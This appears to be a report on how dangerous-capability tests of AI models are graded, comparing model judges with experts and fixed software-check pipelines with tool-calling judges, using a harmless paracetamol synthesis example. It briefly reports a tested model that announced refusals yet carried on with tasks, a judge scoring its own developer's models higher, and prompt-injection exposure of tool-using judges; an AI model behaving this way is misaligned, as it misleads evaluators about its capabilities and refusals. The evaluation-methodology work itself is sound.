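# Fixed Software Checks or Judges That Choose Their Own Tools: Grading Dangerous-Capability Tests of AI Models

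## What is graded, and why a model judge needs checks

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as weapons-related science or computer intrusion. Leading AI companies have committed to running such tests regularly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting the results, describes the tests as a key component of the companies' own safety policies, their voluntary commitments to the White House and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Several companies publish the results in a report alongside a new model and use them to support claims about the model's risk.

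Protections depend on those claims. In its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treated the model as having capabilities relating to the synthesis of non-novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-1), but not novel ones (CB-2). It judged the risk no greater than that of its earlier model Mythos 5 and applied the same protections as for Claude Opus 4.8. A finding of this kind is based on many individual grades, often given by another AI model.

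A grade can be wrong in two directions. Under-rating means grading a capable answer as not capable, so that a danger goes unnoticed and the model ships without the safeguards it needed. McCaslin and colleagues point out that releasing a model whose weights anyone can download is often irreversible. Over-rating brings delays and safeguards that get in the way of legitimate chemists and biologists. It also makes the test less useful, because if every model is rated dangerous, the results can't show which ones are.

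Under-rating is arguably the worse mistake, and companies sometimes act accordingly. In 2025, Anthropic switched on heavier protections for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* examines this case. An inconclusive test can therefore burden a company even when nobody has shown that the model is dangerous.

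### What the tests produce

How hard an output is to grade depends mostly on its form. In April 2026, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in a single assessment that used nearly every form of output.

Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade. SecureBio's virology test has 322 questions on which the model must select every correct option, and a program can compare the selection with an answer key, so no judge is needed. The format's weakness is that recognising a right answer is easier than producing one. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI, for its report on the o3 model, turned a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols into open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. That change meant the test could no longer be graded by comparing selected options with an answer key.

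Judges grade written protocols and other free-text answers. A model can describe a correct procedure in many different ways, and it can also describe a wrong one in confident, well-organised prose. One of SecureBio's tests has 96 questions on rare expert knowledge, and the grader uses a list of what each answer must and must not contain. Human experts can apply such a list, but doing so takes time and money.

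Molecular and genetic designs fall in between. A design is usually a string of letters or a diagram, and programs can test some of its properties directly. For instance, SecureBio asks models for DNA fragments that must fit together and meet a manufacturer's constraints. But a program that reads strings cannot determine whether the finished product would behave as intended in a flask or a cell.

Software can grade working code more easily because it can run it. SecureBio's tests include writing a script for a laboratory robot, and a simulator of the robot is available. Computer security tests rely heavily on software grading. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *SecRespond*, a benchmark discussed later in this section, that most security tests use a fixed ground truth: a multiple-choice key, a secret string that the model has to recover, or the result of running the model's code.

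Action logs record what a model did over many steps, including its commands and their results. Software can often check the end state, but someone still has to interpret the log, which can be surprisingly hard. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 would sometimes announce a refusal and then carry on with the task, occasionally completing it. In one task, every run contained a refusal statement, but the runs still earned points. A simple program that searches for refusal phrases would have missed this. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use such a program in *FUSE*, a framework for testing dangerous capabilities. Their filter labels an answer a refusal if its first 500 characters contain a fixed refusal phrase, whatever follows. They acknowledge that their refusal rate is therefore an upper bound. A deterministic check can also under-rate a model if it tests the wrong property.

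### Judges, rubrics and software checks

A grader is the person, program or model that grades an output. A rubric is the written list of criteria that the grader applies, usually with points attached. A model judge is a language model that grades another model's output. The simplest kind, a text-only judge, is given the answer, the rubric and perhaps a reference answer, and cannot call tools. A software check is a program that tests one stated property of an output, such as whether a chemical structure is valid or whether a piece of code crashes its target.

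This report uses a harmless example throughout in place of hazardous ones. Suppose the test asks for a written plan for making paracetamol, the common painkiller. The model's plan is to start with 10.9 grams of 4-aminophenol, treat it with acetic anhydride, cool the mixture, filter off the crystals and purify them. The plan gives the product's structure in a standard text notation and an expected yield of 20 grams of dry paracetamol. Under the rubric, a grader checks whether the product is right, whether the quantities are consistent, whether any step is missing, and whether a beginner could follow the plan.

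The plan cannot produce 20 grams of dry paracetamol. It starts with a tenth of a mole of 4-aminophenol, and each molecule yields at most one molecule of paracetamol, so the maximum yield is a tenth of a mole, or 15.1 grams. A good text-only judge might catch the error, or it might award full marks because the plan is fluent and has all the expected steps in the expected order. A few lines of code would catch the error every time, provided that someone or something had first extracted the right numbers from the prose and noticed the word "dry", since a damp product could well weigh 20 grams.

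Designers can give the judge such code in two ways. In a fixed pipeline, they decide in advance which software checks run and in what order. Every plan would go through the structure check and the yield calculation, and the judge would receive both results along with the text before ruling. A tool-calling judge decides during grading which tools to call, with what input, and when to stop. It might calculate the yield because 20 grams looked suspicious, or it might skip the calculation. Real systems can also combine the two, requiring some checks and leaving others to the judge.

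Both designs still require judgement. A yield calculation cannot show whether the plan leaves out something that every trained chemist knows and no beginner does, because that depends on what readers know. How useful the checks are therefore depends on how well a judge grades without them.

### How closely judges agree with experts

The most direct evidence on dangerous-capability answers comes from Jin and colleagues. They tested twelve commercial models on chemical and biological material and used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, as the main judge of everything that had no answer key. The judge gave two kinds of score, each out of 100. The defence score rates how well the tested model held back hazardous content in a conversation transcript, so a high score means safe. The harm score rates how usable the hazardous content in an answer is, so a high score means dangerous. The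 harm rubric awards up to 25 points each for completeness, ease of implementation, accessibility of the resources, and novelty beyond public sources. Textbook-level content earns about ten of the 25 points, and operational detail earns all 25.

Three experts in chemical and biological safety then scored 50 of the transcripts and 50 of the answers, without seeing the judge's scores or the names of the models. They agreed closely with one another, with coefficients of 0.91 for defence and 0.85 for harm, where 1 means identical scores. The judge ranked the items in roughly the same order as the experts. Its rank correlation with their average was 0.78 for defence and 0.63 for harm, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. These correlations are imprecise because there were only 50 items, and the 95 per cent interval for harm runs from 0.38 to 0.79. But the judge's scores were much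 higher than the experts', by 23.8 points on defence and 18.4 on harm. On the coefficient for identical scores, the judge and experts reached only about 0.51 for both.

An error that raises two models' scores equally doesn't affect which one is rated more dangerous, but it can change whether a model crosses a fixed threshold. Jin and colleagues set no such threshold. In their results, the experts' mean harm score was 42 and the judge's was 60, so the average answer would exceed a threshold of 50 only by the judge's scores.

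Subtracting 18.4 from every harm score would not fix this, because the gap isn't constant. The median gap was 31.7 points for answers that most of the experts considered safe, 25.5 for borderline answers, and 2.3 for unsafe ones. After the subtraction, the typical unsafe answer would score about 16 points below the experts' rating, and under-rating the worst answers is a more serious mistake than over-rating mild ones.

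On defence, the gap is reversed. The median gap was only 3.5 points for transcripts that the experts considered safe, but 46.0 points for unsafe ones. Since a high defence score means safety, the judge overrated safety most in the conversations where the tested model had leaked most. The same judge therefore made models look safer than the experts thought on the defence scale and more harmful on the other, so it can't be described as erring on the side of caution.

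A curve fits the experts' scores better than subtracting a fixed amount from the judge's scores. Jin and colleagues tried a curve that moves the judge's scores towards the experts' while preserving their order. It lowered the models' average harm scores from between 69 and 78 to between 51 and 56. But fifty answers are few for fitting such a curve, and the researchers rely on the judge only to rank models, not to measure absolute risk.

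Some of the gap may come from the experts rather than the judge. One of the three experts was consistently stricter than the others and never used the top of the harm scale, and stretching that expert's scores to the full range shrinks the harm gap from 18.4 to 15.4 points. The choice of judge also matters. GPT-4o-mini was old and small by the standards of 2026, and it scored answers from OpenAI's own GPT models 7.9 points above the average of five other judges, compared with 1.4 to 2.6 points for other developers' models. A stronger judge might score much closer to the experts, but Jin and colleagues didn't test this because they compared only GPT-4o-mini with them.

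*SecRespond*, from July 2026, makes model judges look far better. In this defensive test, a model receives a copy of a hacked computer's disk and alerts from a security product, and must write reports on what happened and how to repair the damage. Security experts divided the cases into 280 checkpoints. The judges award up to three points for finding a problem and up to two for planning its repair. The final score is the average from three judges, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, which were among the strongest models of early 2026. They used a command-line tool, so they were not strictly text-only, but the tool was provided for reading the reports, not for testing their claims.

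To validate the judges, Wang and colleagues drew 60 checkpoints and had a security expert grade ten attempts at each without seeing the judges' results. The expert's scores and the judges' had a correlation of 0.96. They differed by only 0.15 points on average, with the judges slightly stricter, so the correlation isn't hiding an offset like the one in *FUSE*. Scores also differed by at most one point on 98 per cent of checkpoints, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the scales stop at two or three. With only one expert, the study doesn't show how closely a second would have agreed with the first.

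*ChemExplain* (Chen, Baker and colleagues, October 2026) reports close agreement between a model judge and chemists, but on the quality of test questions. The benchmark has 1,180 multiple-choice questions about why a molecule or reaction behaves as it does, with answers taken from published papers. The judge, GPT-5.2, rated the quality of the questions from 1 to 5, including whether the wrong options were plausible and whether the answer was unambiguous. Eight chemists rated 600 of the same questions. On a measure suited to ratings that bunch at one end of a scale, agreement was 0.919 between the judge and the chemists and 0.913 among the chemists.

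The bunching matters because all 600 questions came from the set that the judge had already passed with an average of at least 4 out of 5. Judge and chemists still differed by about half a point on average. Chen and colleagues also had the chemists rate 60 questions that the judge had rejected, and both gave those a mean of 3.68. That result is reassuring about the screening, but it is weak evidence about grading answers. When the same chemists answered the questions before seeing the source papers, they got 73.3 per cent right on average. People can evidently agree almost perfectly that a question is good while getting about a quarter of their answers wrong, and there is no reason to expect model judges to be different.

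### What separates the cases

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents plan experiments, makes it doubtful that the judge's age explains the whole difference between *FUSE* and *SecRespond*. Its judge scores are averages of scores from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, nearly the same models that did so well in *SecRespond*. On individual reasoning records, correlations between judge and expert were 0.590 and 0.723. Two experts correlated with each other at 0.651, so the judges agreed with an expert about as well as a second expert did, but the experts did not agree very closely. No judge can agree closely with all the experts when they disagree this much about what a sound plan looks like.

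Agreement between model judges and humans seems to depend a good deal on the form of the question. In *ChemOrch* (2025), which covers several chemistry tasks, they agreed on up to 99.75 per cent of yes-or-no items about chemical properties, while their correlation on open answers with a numerical score was 0.796. Yes-or-no criteria do not guarantee high agreement, however. *PRBench* (2025) had judges and experts decide whether each item of an expert-written rubric was present in answers to 101 professional tasks. The better judges reached a kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of about 0.60 with the experts, and the experts reached 0.59 with each other. Professionals still disagree on yes-or-no questions such as whether an answer includes the necessary caveat.

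The evidence suggests that how much of the answer exists before the judge begins matters more.

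## Who decides which checks run

Software checks determine part of a grade before the judge grades the rest. A fixed pipeline and a tool-calling judge would use the same few lines of code to calculate the yield for the paracetamol plan. The two designs differ in who decides whether to run the code, who supplies its numbers, and who decides when to stop checking.

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, give a formal account of judges that carry out checks. In the November 2026 version, they start from the text-only judge:

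$$\hat{y} = J_{\text{LLM}}(x, C)$$

Here $x$ is the answer to grade, $C$ is its context, such as a rubric or reference answer, and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. The judge can use only $x$, $C$ and what it learned in training. If the verdict depends on anything else, such as whether a program runs, the judge has to guess.

An agent judge can go and find out, which You and colleagues write as a loop. Each step begins with the choice of an action:

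$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$$

The action returns an observation, $o_t = \Omega(a_t)$, which then becomes part of the state:

$$s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t)$$

When the loop ends, the judge derives its verdict from the final state:

$$\hat{y} = g(s_T)$$

| Symbol | Meaning | In the paracetamol example |
|---|---|---|
| $s_t$ | The state at step $t$: the answer, the context and all findings so far | At the start, only the plan and the rubric |
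| $\pi$ | The policy, which picks the next action from the current state | "Check the yield next" |
| $a_t$ | The evaluation action | Calculate the maximum yield from 10.9 grams |
| $\Omega$ | Whatever carries out the action | A calculator |
| $o_t$ | The observation that comes back | 15.1 grams |
| $u$ | The update, which adds the observation to the state | Note 15.1 grams beside the claimed 20 |
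| $T$ | The step at which grading ends | After the last check |
| $g$ | The function that turns the final state into a verdict | No points for consistent quantities |

The sign $\sim$ means that the policy gives each possible action a probability and the judge picks an action at random according to those probabilities. The same judge in the same state may therefore act differently on another run, unless the policy gives one action a probability of 1.

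The definition in You et al. covers more than tool-calling judges. It includes any grader that runs at least one real check and uses the result in its verdict, even if it only follows a fixed sequence of searches or tests. Three models that each give an overall score and then vote don't qualify, because none of them has checked anything. Neither does a judge that plans checks but never runs them.

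The equations fit both designs, which differ in $\pi$ and $T$. In a fixed pipeline, the designers write the policy before they see any answer, and grading ends when the list of checks ends. In a tool-calling judge, the judge model is the policy, and grading ends when the model stops. A pipeline is fixed if an outsider with the answer, the designers' code and all the software tools, but no access to any language model, could work out which checks will run on that answer.

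### Forms of control

You and colleagues distinguish three forms of control. The designers can prescribe the checks in advance, the grader can plan them after reading the input but before running anything, or the grader can revise them as observations arrive. It is tempting to read this as a scale that runs from fixed pipelines to free agents. But You and colleagues point out that a fixed rule can also respond to observations, for example when a certain result triggers another check. How adaptive a grader is and who controls it are separate questions, and all six combinations are possible:

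| | The designers' rule decides | The judge model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed in advance | Every plan gets a structure check and a yield calculation | The judge writes one checklist before the test and uses it for every plan |
| Planned from the input | Plans that state a yield get the yield calculation | The judge reads a plan and lists its checks before running any |
| Revised as observations arrive | If one database doesn't recognise a name, the program tries another | The judge sees the 15.1 grams and rereads the plan for the word "dry" |

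The January 2026 version of *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, by the same researchers, places judges on a single scale. Procedural judges follow predefined workflows, reactive judges choose their route or tools based on intermediate results, and self-evolving judges can also rewrite their own rubrics. Rewriting rubrics would be a problem in a dangerous-capability evaluation, because the judge could grade two models against different rubrics.

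The November version also describes four ways of selecting a tool. Under fixed-rule selection, some feature of the case determines the tool, as when a grader called VerifiAgent chooses its checks by the type of reasoning in the answer. Under evidence-triggered selection, used in OpenReward and TALE, the judge first tries to rule without tools and searches only if the support looks weak. Under observation-guided selection, the result of one call shapes the next. Active probing goes furthest, with the judge running a new test or acting on the environment to produce evidence that didn't exist before. For example, a judge could run a script for a laboratory robot in a simulator with unusual volumes to see what fails, though it can't probe a written paracetamol plan by making the drug.

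Most of this experience comes from outside chemistry. You et al. classified the tools of 34 judges by hand and counted 60 uses, of which 17 were code execution and 13 were web search. None of their nine categories is specific to chemistry software.

### The paracetamol plan in a fixed pipeline

*ChemSafetyBench* (Han, Tang and colleagues, 2024) used a short fixed pipeline to grade answers about making chemicals. GPT-4o extracted all the chemical names from an answer, and an external tool looked up each one in the GHS, the international system for classifying hazardous chemicals. Given the results, GPT-4o then scored the answer's safety. GPT-4o scored the answer's quality, which is closer to capability than safety is, without any tool.

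A pipeline for grading the paracetamol plan would need more steps. The first extracts names and quantities from the prose. It should find 4-aminophenol, acetic anhydride and paracetamol, the masses of 10.9 and 20 grams, and the note that the 20 grams are dry. This step can miss details, and sometimes the text itself omits them. *Can Agents Price a Reaction?* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents estimate the cost of reactions, notes that procedures may leave out the number in a chemical name when human readers would know which compound the writer meant. The extractor might, for example, record "aminophenol" without the 4.

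A converter then turns each name into a structure. If it reads "aminophenol" as 2-aminophenol when another isomer was meant, it produces a real compound with the same atoms in a different arrangement. Abbreviations can also be ambiguous: TEA can stand for triethylamine or triethanolamine, which have different weights and prices. In work on *Chemistry by Design (CbyD)* (2026), a dataset of synthesis routes, the drawing program ChemDraw read reagent abbreviations letter by letter and produced meaningless structures. This was among the most common failures, and the project switched to curated dictionaries of reagent labels.

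Next, a program runs a validity test, which checks whether each structure obeys basic rules, such as how many bonds an atom can have. This may catch a garbled abbreviation, but it can't catch 2-aminophenol, because that is a valid molecule.

The pipeline then looks the compounds up in lists such as hazard databases or registers of controlled substances. An empty result doesn't prove that a compound is harmless, because the list may have it under another name.

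The pipeline can now test the route by checking whether the reaction would give the product and whether the quantities fit. *SureRoute* (2026), a system for planning syntheses, includes a checker that looks for competing reactions, a plausible mechanism and precedents in known chemistry. Competing reactions matter even for paracetamol, because 4-aminophenol has two groups that can react with acetic anhydride and only one of them should. The yield calculation is also part of this test. If the extracted masses are right, it returns 15.1 grams and flags the claimed 20.

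Finally, the pipeline gives the judge a report along with the plan. The report might state that all structures are valid, no compound is on a list, the route is plausible and the claimed yield is too high. The judge may misread the report or give it too little weight. It may also trust the report too much, because a pass looks the same whether the check ran on the right compound or the wrong one.

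### Errors that later steps inherit

The missing 4 can go undetected through the whole pipeline. The converter returns a valid structure, the lookup finds another compound's entry, and the route check assesses a reaction that the plan never proposed. The yield calculation is still correct because the two compounds have the same molecular weight. You et al. call this risk upstream lock-in, since a flawed extraction constrains every later judgement.

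Errors in the extracted numbers can raise or lower the grade. If the extractor loses the decimal point and records 109 grams, the calculated maximum yield becomes 151 grams and the impossible claim of 20 grams passes. Suppose instead that a good plan correctly expects 13 grams of product but adds the 4-aminophenol in two portions of 5.45 grams, and the extractor records only one. The calculated maximum is then 7.5 grams, so the plan fails the check and the pipeline under-rates a capable answer.

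Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with dangerous-capability answers, but fact-checking systems have the same problem. Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, had small language models split each claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, and then look for evidence on each part separately. This was less accurate than asking the model directly in ten of twelve combinations of model and dataset, and in the worst case accuracy fell from 88.7 to 61.1 per cent. Comparing the extracted passages with the full claim before the verdict recovered about half of the lost accuracy. A rule-based verifier at the end also helped, but it could not restore a name or an action that the extraction had missed. For a chemistry pipeline, this suggests giving the judge the original plan as well as the report.

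Some inherited errors are much easier to spot than others. When a search in the fact-checking system *CAAFC* (2026) returns irrelevant pages, the system labels the claim "unverifiable" and gives an explanation, so a reader can see that something went wrong. If the system misreads the claim, the error affects the verdict without any such warning. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) gives a small example that resembles the missing 4. In 35 of 150 pairs of extracted phrases, at least one phrase was incomplete or too vague, such as "D" for "vitamin D". A language model then labeled how the phrases in each pair were related. It got 21 pairs wrong, and 13 of those errors appeared in the system's explanations.

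Other studies found less damage. For *VetScore* (2026), which checks long answers to veterinary questions, researchers examined 120 passages that a model had split into separate claims. Eleven had problems, mostly minor, and nothing was missing or invented. Correcting the eleven changed their scores by 0.07 on average, and the average change across all 120 was 0.006. In *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer reviewers, an earlier mistake raised the rate of later errors by 16 percentage points, but most of the final errors had other causes.

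How much an extraction error matters probably depends on how later checks use the detail. A slightly reworded claim about a dog's diet still means roughly the same thing, but a chemical name without its number can mean another compound. So I would guess that chemistry is closer to the bad cases than to the veterinary one.

Designers can also avoid the extraction problem by controlling the answer format. In *From Answers to States*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) had the tested models fill in a template with fields such as the reaction type and the product, then checked the fields with fixed chemistry rules and no model judge. The models often followed the template but failed the chemical checks. In one case, a model predicted the right product but named a reaction type that didn't match the reference. A template suits a dangerous-capability evaluation less well, because the tested model can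 see from it what a complete plan contains. The rubric for the paracetamol plan covers whether any step is missing, and a form with a box for every step would reveal those steps to the model.

### The same plan in a judge's loop

A tool-calling judge starts with the plan and the rubric in its state, $s_0$. The plan's yield of 20 grams of paracetamol from 10.9 grams of 4-aminophenol looks suspiciously high, so the judge calls a calculator, which returns a maximum of 15.1 grams. To check whether water could explain the extra weight, it searches the plan and finds the product described as "dry". It then converts the plan's structure notation into a name and confirms that the product is paracetamol. It stops after these three actions ($T = 3$) and rules that the product is right but the quantities are inconsistent.

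This judge went back to the text when a result raised a question, which a simple pipeline can't do. But the judge's mistakes can carry over into its later steps. If it had typed 109 grams into the calculator, it would have kept the reassuring result in its state and might have stopped investigating.

The loop can also fail in ways a pipeline can't. If the judge doesn't identify anything suspicious, the calculation never runs. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) lists three further failures of chemistry agents: choosing the wrong tool, misreading a valid result, and combining correct operations in an invalid order. You et al. add that judges with access to search engines or other outside systems are exposed to prompt injection, meaning text that contains instructions aimed at the model.

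A model can introduce errors when it writes down a correct tool result. In *Building verifiable databases at scale from the chemical literature*, Chen, Leung and colleagues (2025) gave two general-purpose coding agents a full set of tools for reading published reaction diagrams. Between 71 and 79 per cent of the incorrect products and reactants in the agents' output were structures that the agent had written or edited itself instead of copying from a tool.

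Agents that choose their own tools can also misjudge when to stop. In *Can Agents Price a Reaction?*, agents had four tools and up to 40 steps to estimate the cost of a reaction. Some kept searching for supplier prices without settling on an answer, and others gave up too early. The best agent came within 25 per cent of the true cost on only 50.6 per cent of the reactions.

Those agents were the models under test, not judges, and a fixed formula graded their answers. In *Crucible* (2026), too, AI agents use software to work on chemistry tasks, and deterministic programs grade their submissions. When You et al. count judges' tools, they exclude those that only the tested model uses. This distinction matters because finding an answer is a different task from checking one, so the failure rates of tested agents don't carry over directly to judges. It also matters because a tested model may report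 that its own software confirmed the yield, and the judge should check that claim rather than treat it as a tool verdict.

### Cases on the border

A router can read each answer and send it to one of several fixed pipelines. If the router is a coded rule, such as "answers with a structure go to the chemistry checks", the outsider can predict which checks will run, and the whole system is a fixed pipeline. If the router is a language model, the outsider can't predict the checks, but the model's discretion is limited to choosing the pipeline. A wrong choice still matters, because the answer then misses every check in the right pipeline.

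A judge may be free to choose its tools but required to run one particular check, as the chemistry agent ChemCrow is with its safety check. Such a system doesn't fit into one category, because the mandatory check is fixed and the others are discretionary. Even the mandatory check is only partly fixed if the judge supplies its input. If the judge enters the wrong chemical structure, the check still runs as required but provides no information about the plan.

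The pipeline in *ChemSafetyBench* is fixed because its steps always run in the same order, but its extraction step uses a language model. An outsider couldn't predict which names GPT-4o will extract and send to the hazard tool. A pipeline is fixed if its designers chose the steps, so it can still give different results each time it runs. If a designer replaced the hazard tool with a second language model, the pipeline would still be fixed but would no longer contain a software check.

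### Should the judge choose?

The case for letting the judge choose has two premises. The first is that outputs vary more than designers can foresee. In the January version of their survey, You and colleagues say that procedural judges can't adapt to new situations because their decision rules are predetermined. They don't test this claim, but work by Chen, Leung and colleagues on reaction diagrams supports it. The rule-based program OpenChemIE wrote exact structures when a diagram followed the program's conventions, but otherwise missed most of the reactions. Its score for completeness and accuracy ranged from 1.8 to 63.7 per cent across four kinds of source.

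Fixed answer keys can have a similar weakness. In one of *Crucible*'s tasks, a model proposes up to ten routes to a molecule, and the grader checks whether the route from a patent is among them. A good route that nobody patented would earn no credit. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, this would underrate the model's capability.

The objection is that answers can vary widely while the properties that need checking stay the same. Almost any synthesis plan has a product, starting materials and quantities, however the tested model words it. Reading the plan may require a flexible judge model, but that doesn't mean the judge should decide whether to calculate the yield. Designers can also add branches and new checks when they see a pipeline fail. Fixed checks work less well for computer intrusion, where the tested model may take a path no designer considered.

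The second premise is that the judge can tell what needs checking. The judge has the actual answer in front of it, while the designers could only guess at future answers, so it might well notice that 20 grams is too much. But noticing an error takes much of the same knowledge as avoiding it. Designers add tools because the judge's own knowledge is unreliable, yet a judge that chooses its own checks relies on that knowledge to decide when to use them. It therefore has no reason to check a fluent plan that it finds convincing.

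The same problem can make ratings too low. A judge may be certain that an unfamiliar but valid step is wrong and reject the plan without looking the step up. You et al. warn that a judge without outside evidence may penalise valid approaches it doesn't know. A search tool doesn't prevent this if the judge doesn't use it.

Some evidence suggests that a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. In the study of reaction diagrams, the average gap between the base model's stated confidence and its accuracy was 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. A separate scorer, which Chen, Leung and colleagues calibrated on known results, had a gap of 0.02. Even that scorer missed misread structures more often when they formed a valid molecule than when something was obviously missing from them. The later section on tool choice discusses how often judges skip a check they needed.

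Even if both premises are true, it doesn't follow that the judge should have full control, because seeing what needs checking is only one of several jobs. ChemEAGLE, a system built by Chen, Leung and colleagues, divides up the jobs. A language model plans the work and decides which molecule in a diagram is which, and programs copy the structures so that the model never has to retype them. ChemEAGLE scored 80.2 and 77.8 per cent with two different base models, while the better of the general-purpose agents, which had the same base models and tools, scored 47.7 per cent. This suggests that a model's judgement can be useful without the model handling every step. The comparison with grading is limited, though, because ChemEAGLE extracts reactions, and it isn't a fixed pipeline, since a model does the planning.

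A grader could divide the work in a similar way. Every plan would get the structure check and the yield calculation, and the judge could add checks but not remove these two. The judge could still follow up anything odd, but could no longer skip the calculation because a plan reads well. This would cost more, and it would not fix a bad extraction. The benchmarks that You and colleagues review can't show whether it would produce better grades, because they don't separate the effect of choosing tools from those of planning, gathering evidence and deciding when to stop.

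## What chemistry and biology software can verify

A tool verdict is the result a software check returns. It means the same thing whether a fixed pipeline or a judge ran the check, but its reliability depends on how the software produced it.

Some checks are exact computations, such as the yield calculation for the paracetamol plan. Others look something up in a database, and their results are only as reliable as its entries. The rest are learned predictions, in which a model trained on many past reactions or sequences estimates the result for a new one.

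Predictions from trained models need the most care because they can be wrong in the same way as the judge. A reaction predictor and a language model may have been trained on the same published reactions, so both may accept the same wrong product. Their agreement then looks like independent confirmation but adds little evidence.

| Check | Input | Output | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name conversion | A chemical name | A structure, or an error | Computation or lookup, depending on the name |
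| Validity test | A structure | Valid or invalid | Exact computation |
| List lookup | A name, registry number or structure | Found or not found | Lookup |
| Reaction or route prediction | Starting materials, or a target molecule | A likely product, or a likely route | Learned prediction |
| Sequence comparison | A DNA or protein sequence | The closest known sequences and how similar they are | Computation over a database |
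| Assembly simulation | A set of DNA fragments | The sequence they would form | Exact computation |

A check gives a false pass when it misses a fault it should catch, and a false fail when it fails an answer that doesn't have that fault. A false fail can lead to under-rating the model's capability.

### From a name to a valid structure

Most chemistry software reads structures in SMILES, a notation that writes atoms and bonds as a line of text. Paracetamol, for example, is `CC(=O)Nc1ccc(O)cc1`.

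A systematic chemical name describes the molecule's structure, so a program such as OPSIN can work out the structure by applying the naming rules. A name like "paracetamol" doesn't describe the structure, so a converter has to look it up. ChemCrow, the chemistry agent presented in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023), uses both methods. Its converter searches a supplier's catalogue, then the public database PubChem, and uses OPSIN only if both fail. The paper's description of the converter gives no error rate.

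A successful conversion shows that the name matches some structure, but not that the writer meant that compound. A typical false pass is "aminophenol" without its position number. Misspelt or informal names that any chemist would understand are the typical false fails.

One molecule can have several correct SMILES strings. `Oc1ccc(NC(C)=O)cc1` is also paracetamol, written from the other end, but a letter-by-letter comparison would mark it wrong. Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, avoided this error when they trained ether0, a model that answers chemistry questions with structures. Their program rewrites both structures in a standard form and then compares the text. The comparison is strict because it also covers the molecule's three-dimensional arrangement.

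One of ether0's tasks uses a looser comparison. The model must propose the structure of a compound found in an organism from its formula and some background, which often isn't enough to settle the answer. The program lists small structural features of the proposed molecule, $A$, and of the true one, $B$, and calculates their similarity:

$$T = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

An answer counts as correct if $T$ is at least 0.7. If the two molecules have 30 distinct features between them and share 21, $T$ is 0.7 and the answer passes, even though it may be a different compound. The calculation is exact, but it measures similarity, so it wouldn't be enough for a rubric that requires the right product.

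The validity test is simpler and covers only basic rules, such as the number of bonds per atom. A pass doesn't show that anyone could make the compound or that it would be stable enough to store. A small notation error can also make the program reject an answer that is otherwise right. For example, if a model leaves out the last "1" in the string for paracetamol, the ring never closes and the answer fails. Standard bonding rules may also reject unusual but real compounds, including some that contain metals.

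### Looking a compound up

A list lookup shows only whether a given identifier is on a given list. ChemCrow's check searches several official lists of chemical weapons and their precursors for a compound's registry number. In one demonstration, Bran and colleagues asked ChemCrow how to make paracetamol. The check found no match, so the agent gave a procedure with general safety advice.

The result for the same plan could change if the grader used a different list. Acetic anhydride, one of the plan's two starting materials, is on the United Nations list of substances used in making illegal drugs. A grader that searched that list would flag the plan, even though it is for making a common painkiller.

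A match against a list of controlled compounds, or the lack of one, is weak evidence about a model's capability. If a model names a controlled compound to warn against it, a pipeline that extracts every name from the answer will still report a match. A capable answer may also involve only unlisted compounds, which produce no match.

False passes typically occur when the list has a compound under another name, such as acetaminophen, the American name for paracetamol. Converting both names to structures solves this, but a wrong conversion can produce a false match with another compound. Looking up a name may also send it to an outside service, which a confidential evaluation might not allow.

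Lookups can also go wrong for technical reasons. To check whether starting materials are for sale, Narayanan and colleagues stored manufacturers' catalogues in a Bloom filter, a compact index that never misses a listed compound but sometimes matches an unlisted one. With ten bits of memory per compound and well-chosen settings, such a filter wrongly matches a little under one per cent of unlisted compounds. These errors cause false passes in a purchasability check and would cause false alarms in a hazard-list check.

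Some tools combine database lookups with answers generated by a language model. ChemCrow's safety summary draws on PubChem, but GPT-4 may fill in information the database lacks, as long as the summary states this. A judge that overlooked the statement could mistake GPT-4's guess for a database entry.

### Predicting a reaction

A reaction predictor takes the starting materials and returns the most likely product. A route planner works backward from the target molecule to materials a chemist could buy. Passing either check means that the proposed chemistry resembles reactions the software was trained on, but the reaction may still fail under the conditions in the plan.

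The best validation figure is for the Molecular Transformer, which predicts reaction products and was trained on nearly 480,000 reactions from US patents. Narayanan and colleagues tested it on reactions from a newer collection, after filtering out overlaps with the patent data, and it predicted the right product for only 64.1 per cent of them, though Bran and colleagues, whose agent uses a service based on it, describe its predictions as highly accurate.

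For a grader, this figure translates directly into a rate of false fails. Suppose a model states the correct product of a reaction like those in the test, and the grader accepts it only if the Molecular Transformer names the same one. Then

$$P(\text{fail} \mid \text{correct product}) = 1 - 0.641 = 0.359$$

and the grader rejects more than a third of the correct answers.

The same figure doesn't give the rate of false passes. A wrong answer passes only if the predictor makes the same mistake as the model being tested. There are usually many possible wrong products, so this is unlikely if the model and the predictor err in unrelated ways, but it can be common if both have learned the same error. To measure the false-pass rate, a developer has to collect wrong answers from real models and count how many the predictor confirms.

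Narayanan and colleagues used this predictor to check the one-step reactions their trained model proposed for making a given molecule. An answer counted as correct if every starting material was in the catalogue filter and the Molecular Transformer predicted the target as the product. Unlike the patent comparison in *Crucible*, this check accepts any reaction that meets both conditions. The target molecules came from well-established types of reaction, which a predictor probably handles better than the reactions in the newer collection. The rate of false fails in this task may therefore be lower than 36 per cent.

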